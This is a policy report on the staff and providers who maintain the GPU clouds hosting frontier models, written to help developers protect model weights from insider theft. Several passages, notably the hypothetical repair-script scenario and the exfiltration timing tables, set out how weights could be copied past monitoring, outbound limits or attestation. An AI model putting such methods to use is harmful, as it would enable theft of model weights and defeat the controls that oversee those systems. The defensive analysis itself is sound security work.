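TikTok's arrangement with Oracle shows how large the job can be. From 2022 TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, put its American users' data under a separate US unit and stored it on Oracle's cloud. Oracle was also supposed to inspect the source code, much of which ByteDance's engineers in China continued to write. In 2024 the US Justice Department told a federal appeals court that the code had 2 billion lines and that Oracle would need about three years to review it, by which time the engineers would have changed much of it.

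The US government did not consider that arrangement sufficient. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over protecting American users' data, with Oracle as its security partner and one of its main investors. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent. The new owners have more control over what they release, but they too have to understand a huge program that other people wrote.

Local staff can steal data too, as Linwei Ding did at Google in California, and criminals and foreign intelligence services can recruit them. A smaller staff reduces the risk somewhat. If each engineer has the illustrative 1-in-1,000 chance of giving in to a recruiter each year, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent a year for 53 people, compared with 18 percent for 200. But a small team may have to give each member wider access, so one corrupt engineer could do more damage.

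For a defense ministry that mainly fears one hostile government, keeping that country's residents out of administrator jobs is worth a 15 percent premium. A company that fears theft by any insider would get less protection for the same premium. It might do better to choose a cloud whose operators cannot read its data, even if some of those operators work abroad.

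## Who maintains the GPU clouds that run frontier models, and from where?

Outsiders can identify most of the companies that host frontier models but know little about the people who maintain the machines. Contracts and stock-market filings show which cloud a developer pays, roughly how much, and sometimes where the data center is. It is much harder to find out where the on-call engineers work, or who employs the technicians who replace broken GPUs.

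### The hosts in late 2026

The companies that host Anthropic's Claude models are the easiest to trace because Anthropic had to describe its largest contracts in order to list its shares in November 2026. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* tabulates the contracts. A week after the filing, Anthropic raised the minimum it owes Google to $121.3 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

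OpenAI has published no such filing, so figures for its contracts are less certain. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI Compute Contracts* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI also signed an $11.9 billion contract in 2025 with CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, according to The Decoder's *Coreweave signs multi-year cloud deal with Anthropic to power Claude*. CoreWeave says in its *2025 Annual Report* that nine of the ten leading model providers are its customers.

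| Developer | Host | Chips or site | Size and state of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon's Trainium, among others | At least $110 billion, to 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs at Colossus and Colossus II | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
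| Anthropic | Nscale | Nvidia GPUs in West Virginia | Up to $44.6 billion; due to open in late 2027 |
| Anthropic | Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion, much of it in doubt |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | Nvidia GPUs in the United States | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Stargate data centers | About $300 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Azure | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | | $11.9 billion (2025 contract) |

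Some of this hosting is still only planned. Patience reported on November 19 that Lambda had missed a deadline for leasing a building, which lets Anthropic cancel $34.9 billion of the contract, and that Nscale had not yet found its financing. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* gives late 2027 as the opening date for Nscale's first building, so Nscale may not yet have hired the people who will maintain it.

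The prospectus is also an incomplete list of hosts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared it with the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. Akamai, which runs a large network for delivering web content, reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but the prospectus does not name it. A small contract could matter more for security than a large one, depending on which models run there. Anthropic treats all its computing as one shared pool for training, research and serving customers, so an outsider cannot tell from the contracts which hosts hold its newest model weights.

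### Up to four companies around one machine

The model developer owns the weights, and the GPU cloud rents out the servers. A landlord often owns the building, and a hardware vendor makes the servers and supplies their firmware. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle operates the servers and Nvidia makes the GPUs. Each company has its own staff and may also use contractors.

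A large cloud provider can also rent computing capacity from another company. Microsoft, for example, supplied around 67 percent of CoreWeave's income until 2026, The Decoder reports. A developer that signs with Microsoft and studies its access controls may therefore also need to ask whether its work will run on another company's servers, where different people have administrator rights.

Anthropic wants to depend less on the large cloud providers, which compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic's models could then run without a cloud provider's control plane or the engineers who operate it. But the partners' staff would still work in the buildings, and somebody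 would have to repair the machines.

Some companies in the chain provide money or credit and may have no access to the machines. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google agree to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a GPU cloud, stops paying. Such a guarantee gives them a financial interest in the machines but does not by itself let them log in.

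SpaceX combines several of these roles. It rents GPUs at its Colossus sites to Anthropic and also develops a competing model, Grok. SpaceX says in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II and renting capacity there to Anthropic. Anthropic warns investors that the large clouds could "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. That warning is about commercial information, and nobody has shown that a host copied a customer's weights. Still, because SpaceX develops a competing model, its staff would gain more from a stolen copy of Claude than electricians working for a data center landlord would.

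### What the provider keeps on a bare-metal server

Developers who train large models often rent hundreds or thousands of bare-metal servers at a time to get each machine's full performance. The provider may then have no login to the operating system, but it can still affect the machine in several ways.

The provider typically hands over a server by using the management controller to switch it on and boot it from a disk image sent over the network. The image contains an operating system, GPU drivers and the customer's first login. The customer can then change the passwords, remove the provider's programs and encrypt the disks. But the provider keeps the management controller, which it needs to restart a frozen machine, update firmware and take the server back when the contract ends.

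An engineer with access to the controller can restart the server from a different image and read any disk the customer left unencrypted. Restarting interrupts whatever was running, so the customer should notice. A changed firmware version is easier to miss, especially if the provider updates firmware regularly.

Many customers also want the provider to run some software for them. CoreWeave's customers can use Slurm on Kubernetes, which combines two widely used programs. Slurm assigns training jobs to machines, and Kubernetes starts programs and keeps them running across a cluster. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US stock-market regulator, also describes Mission Control, a program that CoreWeave and its customers use to set up machines, manage work and monitor performance.

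These services save developers a lot of work, but they can restore some of the provider access that bare metal removed. An administrator with full rights over a Kubernetes cluster can usually start a program with complete control of any machine in it. Whether a provider's engineers have such rights depends on how the provider and customer divide the administration of the service. The term "bare metal" is therefore a poor guide to who can reach the weights, unless the customer also controls the scheduling software.

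The provider normally runs the storage and the network too. CoreWeave's storage service keeps copies of files close to the GPUs to load them faster, so a model's weights can also be stored outside their original folder. During training, developers often split a model among many GPUs, and the machines exchange pieces of the weights over the network at every step. Someone who controlled the network switches could copy that traffic if the developer had not encrypted it, though reassembling a model from it would take skill.

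Stealing a finished model's weights is simpler, and a GPU cloud's fast connections make it quick. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. CoreWeave offers customers direct connections of 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second. Moving the file would take about 27 minutes on the slowest and 40 seconds on the fastest, if the storage could keep up. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second it would take almost two days, so an engineer abroad would probably send the weights to another rented server first. A monitoring system might have less than a minute to react.

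### How often technicians open the machines

GPU clusters need repairs far more often than people used to ordinary servers might expect. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and, according to its 2024 paper, recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' memory, and 35 to network switches and cables.

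Meta would have replaced about 9 percent of its GPUs in a year if each of the 220 failures of a GPU or its memory had led to a replacement and the rate had held. At that failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 such failures a day. These estimates are rough because a technician can sometimes fix a GPU by restarting or reseating it.

Meta's figures are for the H100, which is now at least two generations old. Nscale plans to supply Anthropic with Vera Rubin systems, in which 72 GPUs work together in one rack. Newer chips may fail less often once manufacturers have fixed the early defects, but the racks are more complicated, and many use liquid cooling, with pumps and hoses that can fail or leak. Operators have published few comparably detailed figures for these systems.

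Software usually detects a failure, removes the affected server from the job and restarts training on a spare machine, so a technician does not have to arrive within minutes. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. The restart relies on checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saves at regular intervals, so frequent failures also lead to more copies of unfinished weights in storage.

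The provider takes back the broken server, runs its own diagnostic software and sends a technician to replace the failed part, which the vendor may then collect. A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a technician who removes a dead GPU doesn't take the model weights with it. A solid-state drive keeps its contents, so encrypting the local drives matters a lot in a building where people remove hardware every day.

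Frequent repairs also make it easier for a technician to plant a device for a memory attack such as TEE.fail without being noticed. Opening the same machine twice in a month might attract attention in a bank's server room, but it would be routine in a large GPU cluster.

### Where the staff work

A company's head office is a poor guide to where its engineers are. Nscale is based in London, but the machines it has promised to Anthropic will be in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). The technicians will have to be there too, but the engineers could be in Britain, the United States or anywhere else with a good internet connection.

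CoreWeave has its head office in New Jersey and operated 43 data centers at the end of 2025, connected by a network across North America and Europe. The machines it rents to Anthropic are in the United States, according to Techzine's *Anthropic leases data center capacity from CoreWeave*. Keeping one technician on site at all times in each data center would take about 226 people, at 5.25 people per position, and large GPU sites need many more than one technician at a time. CoreWeave says it depends on outside data-center and IT service providers, so their staff may do some of this work, but it isn't clear how much.

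Nebius is a better-documented case of a company whose engineers, offices and machines are in different countries. Its annual report for 2024 (*Form 20-F*) gives an address at Schiphol, near Amsterdam. The company used to be the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest search company, and sold its Russian businesses in July 2024. Many of the engineers who stayed had built Yandex's systems before moving abroad. Nebius' press releases have listed research and development hubs in Europe, North America and Israel.

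Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex, is the founder and chief executive of Nebius (Nebius, 2026). He publicly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2023. Nebius is building a very large data center in Independence, Missouri. Once it opens, an American customer could store its model weights there while engineers in Amsterdam or Tel Aviv help maintain the systems around them.

That would be ordinary offshore support, with the same risks as anywhere else. An engineer's past job at Yandex is not evidence of loyalty to the Russian government, and many people left Russia because they opposed the government. A customer could reasonably ask whether anyone with administrator rights still works in Russia or has family there whom officials could threaten. It should ask other providers, including those without a Russian founder, the same questions about Russia and China.

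Nebius also designs some of its own servers, which it says deliver about 20 percent more AI computing per watt. This could reduce its dependence on outside server makers, but it would also make its own hardware and firmware engineers more important, and they may never appear on a list of people with access to customers' machines.

### Young providers and large clouds

Large cloud providers seem to describe their access controls in far more detail than newer ones do. CoreWeave says in its business overview that it follows "top-tier industry best practices" and names identity management, storage encryption and network controls. These controls are relevant, but a customer would also need to know who can bypass them.

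CoreWeave also cites its top rating from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that compares GPU clouds, as recognition of its performance, reliability and scale. The rating is useful to a buyer choosing where to train a model, but it is no substitute for an audit of staff access. A SOC 2 Type 2 report would be stronger evidence if it covered the management controllers and the people who use them.

A GPU cloud is arguably safer than its short history suggests, because it offers far fewer services than AWS and so needs fewer specialist teams. With ten teams instead of ninety, it could keep one position per team filled with about 53 people instead of 473. At the illustrative 1-in-1,000 risk per person, the chance that at least one gives in to a recruiter in a year would be about 5 percent instead of 38 percent. A customer renting bare metal also has no hypervisor to worry about.

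But those calculations assume that each person has the same access in both companies. At a small provider, one engineer might manage the firmware, the storage and the logs that are supposed to record his actions. Separating those jobs requires more staff, and fast-growing companies are often short of staff. CoreWeave went from 10 data centers at the end of 2023 to 43 two years later, while its annual revenue rose from $229 million to $5.1 billion.

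CoreWeave has also disclosed material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. These accounting problems suggest that some internal controls lagged behind the company's growth, but they don't show that its servers are insecure.

Poor separation of duties seems the bigger worry for frontier weights, because a thief needs only one person with enough access and a single theft is worthwhile. A small provider that separated duties properly could well be safer than a large one, but few providers publish enough for customers to tell.

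Much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered belongs to the large clouds, whose controls are better documented, though still with gaps. For example, Microsoft's lists of staff locations don't show who works on the GPU servers that AI developers rent.

### What each provider discloses

The table combines providers' statements with reporting on their contracts. Blank cells mark open questions and are not evidence that a provider is hiding something.

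| Provider | Where engineers and support staff work | Data centers | Who works on site | Limits on staff access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | US citizens administer GovCloud; EU residents run the European Sovereign Cloud | | AWS employees, in the European Sovereign Cloud | No login to Nitro servers; limits in the service terms |
| Google | | | | Optional customer approval and access logs, with exceptions |
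| Microsoft | Lists of countries where staff may need access to data | Its own; also rents capacity from CoreWeave | | Temporary rights; optional customer approval, with exceptions |
| Oracle | No Chinese support for US federal customers | Rents buildings at Abilene, Texas | | |
| CoreWeave | | 43 at the end of 2025, in North America and Europe | | General description of access management and encryption |
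| Nebius | Development hubs in Europe, North America and Israel | Building one in Missouri | | |
| Nscale | | Planned in West Virginia | | |
| Lambda | | Leases at least some space | | |
| SpaceX | | Colossus and Colossus II | | |

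## What should an AI developer require before its weights sit on such a cloud?

An AI developer should require its cloud provider to disclose who can reach the machines that hold its weights, and to set up those machines so that none of these people can copy the weights without someone else's involvement. Published security standards cover some of this, but they concentrate on the developer's own staff and systems, so most requirements for the provider have to go into the contract.

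### Why weights differ from most government data

A tenth of a model's weights is close to useless to a thief, but one complete copy lets him run the model for as long as he likes. Most government data consists of many records that differ in value, so a spy who copies a tenth of an agency's emails may still learn a good deal.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. The American research institute RAND (2024) cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Training budgets have grown a lot since then.

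Nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights, and training a new model doesn't disable the old one. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. But weights lose value as better models appear, so delaying a theft by a few months has some value.

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques developers use to build better models, some of which a person can pick up from a screen or pass on in a short conversation. An offshore engineer could, for example, remember a training method seen during a repair.

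### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
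| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

These times double at two bytes per parameter. A thief could also halve the original times by rounding each parameter to half a byte before sending it, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

An outbound limit of 10 megabits per second would give a monitoring team nine days to notice a theft. The limit can be this low because a model's text answers are tiny compared with its weights. A reply sent at 50 tokens per second, at about four characters per token, needs 1.6 kilobits per second. The connection could carry roughly 6,000 such replies at once, ignoring overhead. Images and video would need much more.

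The limit has some weaknesses. It won't restrain the provider's network engineers if they can lift it by themselves, so any change should require the developer's consent. A thief could copy the file at 1 megabit per second, hidden among ordinary replies, and finish in three months. A thief with access to 20 sites could take a twentieth of the file from each and finish in about 11 hours.

A developer also has legitimate reasons to move weights between sites. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose keeping machines with direct access to the weights in isolated enclaves, each within one building. Anything too large for the limit on outbound data would leave on encrypted physical media. The draft concedes that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

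Some security experts RAND interviewed considered these limits incredibly useful, with little harm to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. The disagreement may partly reflect different uses, since a low limit disrupts a site that only sends text to customers much less than one that trains models.

Limits on outbound data don't stop a technician from walking out with a drive, which can hold several terabytes and fit in a pocket. So a developer also needs the drives to be encrypted, with the keys kept elsewhere.

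### Security levels for weights

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers a system should be able to stop. Its 2026 report adds parallel levels for algorithmic insights and leaves the levels for weights in place.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures that bear on hosts and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Use of cloud providers' data centers |
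| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centers, logged visits, review of suppliers' security; insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Several people must authorize sensitive access; suppliers' security must match the developer's |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing; output limits that hardware enforces |
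| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

A developer at SL2 could review its host's security and still have no defense against the host's administrators. RAND calls insiders "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level.

An offshore engineer working under a state's orders is hard to place in these levels. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but an intelligence service that recruits an engineer can also give him better tools and advice, which points to SL4 or higher. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

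The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. A large host's storage and network engineers alone could exceed that number.

In the scheme Thiergart and colleagues describe, only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. A vendor's technician would need a continuous escort from that group, and the developer would log everything the technician did.

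The draft also acknowledges that private companies have limited ability to investigate people. A company can check public records and interview references, but it may need government help to detect a recruit of a foreign intelligence service. This also limits what a developer can achieve through a contract with a host.

### What developers promise

Anthropic has published detailed statements about insiders. Its "ASL-3" protections, in use since May 2025, are meant to defend weights against non-state attackers. They include limits on outbound bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions, according to Anthropic's report on them.

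In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard, which already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's worry about weapons risks was that many people would use an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a trick that bypasses the safeguards than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk.

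That reasoning is weaker for a model on rented machines, because the host's administrators and technicians might also be able to steal it. Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's exclusion covers them. The 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. If "insider" includes a host's staff, the standard didn't cover a cloud administrator with such access. If it means only Anthropic's own people, the administrator was an outsider, and Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams.

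An online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this promise covers espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The policy's wording allows that reading. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic meets such a standard without knowing what staff at its cloud providers can do.

In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, so the exclusion probably still describes how far they reach. The policy recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could substitute for scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls strong enough to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot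 commit to following them unilaterally".

The policy appears to set no separate requirements for hosts' staff. But it assigns a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with the policy, and that review would be a sensible place to check what access a host's staff have.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework also linked its security recommendations to RAND's levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed controls such as access management and independent audits. An investor or regulator should ask all three companies whether they count a host's administrator as an insider, an outside attacker or neither.

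### Section 1513

Some hosts may soon face binding rules on weights. The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the defense secretary to create a security framework for AI systems the department acquires and write it into procurement rules. The section explicitly covers model weights and applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the systems. The strictest requirements, which are for the most capable systems, must offer protection similar to what national security systems receive.

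The section's language on insiders refers to risks to and from "the workforce of the Department of Defense". It doesn't mention a contractor's workforce or insiders working for a foreign state, but the secretary could include both because the framework must cover all relevant aspects of security, including theft.

The section applies to companies that have an agreement with the department, so it doesn't seem to cover a third-party GPU cloud whose only contract is with the AI developer, unless the new rules make the developer pass its obligations on to the cloud. The section also gives the department no authority over models it has not acquired.

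Congress told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development. It set no deadline for the framework but required a status update by mid-June 2026, 180 days after enactment.

In section 6601 of the same act, Congress ordered the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the agency is to share the guidance with private companies too. The guidance could help a developer judge its hosts, but it does not give the developer a right to inspect them.

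### Eight requirements for the contract

Besides encrypted drives and an outbound limit, a developer should ask for the following.

1. An inventory of every person and subcontractor with access, by country. For each person, it should give the employer, the place of work, the systems within reach and how the employer checked the person's identity. Without it, the developer cannot tell whether a host relies on staff in a country of concern. The inventory would also be a useful recruiting list for a spy, so the host could give the developer numbers in place of names and let an auditor check who they are.

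2. No standing access. The host's staff should have only just-in-time access, so that a stolen account is useless most of the time. Anthropic planned the same rule for its own employees in 2024, when it described temporary access to weights with the smallest possible set of permissions, according to a policy page by Anthropic (2026).

3. Approval by the developer. The host should show the developer the planned commands, or name a procedure the developer has already tested, before anyone touches a machine that holds weights. A description of the fault isn't enough. The host should remain free to switch a machine off without asking, since that may prevent a fire and does not expose the weights.

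4. No provider access to management controllers while the developer is using the machines. The host can open access for a repair after the developer has moved its work elsewhere and withdrawn the keys. If the host refuses, the weaker alternative is to log every session in a system its own staff cannot edit.

5. Attestation before keys are released. The developer's key system should run outside the host's control and refuse any machine whose hardware, firmware or software is not on an approved list. It should check again after every restart and repair. Researchers have forged attestation reports by tampering with memory, so this works only alongside physical security. Thiergart and colleagues would also have developers test a sample of AI processors before accepting them, to confirm that the host really cannot read their memory.

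6. Destruction of failed drives on site. A broken drive often can't carry out a command to erase itself, although a laboratory may still be able to read it. Two people should match its serial number to the inventory, destroy it and record the result. This matters even if the drives are encrypted, since an engineer may have set up the encryption wrongly. It also means the vendor cannot take the drive away for a warranty claim.

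7. Notice of staffing changes. The host should tell the developer before it adds a support office in another country, hires a new subcontractor or comes under new ownership. The developer needs enough time to object or move its weights. If the host suspects someone with access of wrongdoing, it should say so the same day.

8. Audit rights that reach the landlord and the hardware vendor. A developer usually has no contract with either, so the host has to include the right in its own agreements with them. Thiergart and colleagues recommend passing security requirements down to subcontractors and looking as far as fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. The developer should choose and pay the auditor. As one test, the auditor could try to copy a dummy file the size of the model and see who notices. RAND includes attempts to steal the weights among its measures for SL4.

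Developers should not leave vetting entirely to suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms could use its models without the usual biological-weapons filters until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic found that many of the vendors screened inadequately. The case shows that a developer can depend on a very large outside workforce without adequate checks, but it is not evidence about theft by hosts, because the workers could chat with the models but did not maintain the machines.

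### Two hypothetical providers

Suppose a developer wants to serve a one-terabyte model and has two offers. The first provider uses engineers abroad, who send commands to poorly trained local escorts, and its servers have no attestation. The second employs only local staff and provides attestation on every server. Both encrypt their drives, and neither limits outbound traffic.

| Threat | Escorted offshore support, no attestation | Local staff, attested machines |
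|---|---|---|
| An engineer abroad hides a copying program in a repair script | Serious risk | Low risk, unless local staff paste in an outside expert's commands |
| A hacker steals an administrator's account | The hacker may be able to read the weights in memory | The hacker can stop machines but should see only encrypted memory |
| A foreign government pressures staff | Depends on where the engineers live | Harder, but possible through family or property abroad |
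| A technician attaches a device to a server's memory | Possible, though easier methods exist | Serious risk if an administrator helps |
| Somebody corrupts signed firmware | Possible | Possible |

At the first provider, an engineer could submit a script that collects error logs and also starts a second program. The escort pastes in the script, the repair works and the session ends. The second program then reads the weights from memory and sends them out, which takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. The developer's key system cannot prevent this, because it released the key without checking the machine.

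This provider could reduce the risk quickly by limiting outbound data and letting the developer approve each script. It would be better for qualified local operators to write the commands themselves. Attestation would take longer if the provider had to buy new servers. With all of these measures in place, the engineers abroad would still learn how the systems work.

At the second provider, the main remaining danger is that an administrator and a technician work together, or that one employee does both jobs. Local criminals can bribe the staff, and the staff's own government may be able to compel them. The developer should therefore insist on separate administrator and technician roles, cameras in the server hall, and two people at every repair of a live machine.

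The second offer is clearly better for serving the model, mostly because of attestation. A provider with engineers abroad and well-attested machines might be safer than one with local staff and no attestation. The second provider would lose much of its advantage for training across many servers, where confidential computing still works poorly. The developer would then depend more on the provider's staff and on its own control of the network.

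### Cost, repairs and bargaining power

The most obvious objection is cost. A developer would need about 11 employees to keep two on duty around the clock to approve requests. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $3.3 million a year, or less than 0.2 percent of a hypothetical $2 billion annual hosting contract.

Confidential computing would cost much more. One well-tuned test of serving measured a loss of roughly 3 percent, which on the same contract would be about $60 million of computing a year. If the machines did only training, the measured slowdowns of 11 to 24 percent would bring the yearly loss to between $220 million and $480 million. A developer can therefore reasonably start by using confidential computing for serving, and protect training with tighter limits on staff access until the hardware improves.

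Waiting for approval matters little for most hardware repairs because software moves the work to a spare machine, though hosts may also object to the delay. At the failure rate Meta reported, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 failures a day. If each failure put an eight-GPU server out of use for an extra day, about 200 more GPUs would be idle at any time, or 0.2 percent of the cluster. If each took a whole 72-GPU rack out of use, as could happen with newer systems, the figure would be 1.8 percent.

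A fault that stops the entire cluster is more expensive. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a 15-minute wait for approval would waste $75,000. The developer can avoid most of these waits by approving common emergency procedures in advance, and it should keep an expert on call for the rest. Some delay would remain, and a developer that cannot tolerate it may have to accept more risk to its weights.

Bargaining power is the hardest problem. Computing capacity is scarce, and a small developer that demands an audit of the cloud provider may lose its place to another customer. Even a large developer has little influence once it has signed a multi-year contract. Thiergart and colleagues similarly point out that developers have to ask for security features in chips before the manufacturer finishes the design.

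Developers would have more influence if they asked for the same terms. They could agree on these in the task force behind the draft, which includes engineers from AI companies and data-center operators. A host that has already changed its systems for one customer can offer others the same protection more cheaply. Some hosts will still refuse to share staff details, for instance because the same engineers serve other customers. An independent auditor could check those details and report only whether the host meets the terms.

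A developer that cannot get all eight requirements should decide which models to place with the host, perhaps putting older or less capable ones there and keeping its newest weights elsewhere. For a model it only wants to serve, attestation and the outbound limit are probably the most important requirements to get, because they restrict remote staff in every country and depend less on the host's judgment about whom to trust.
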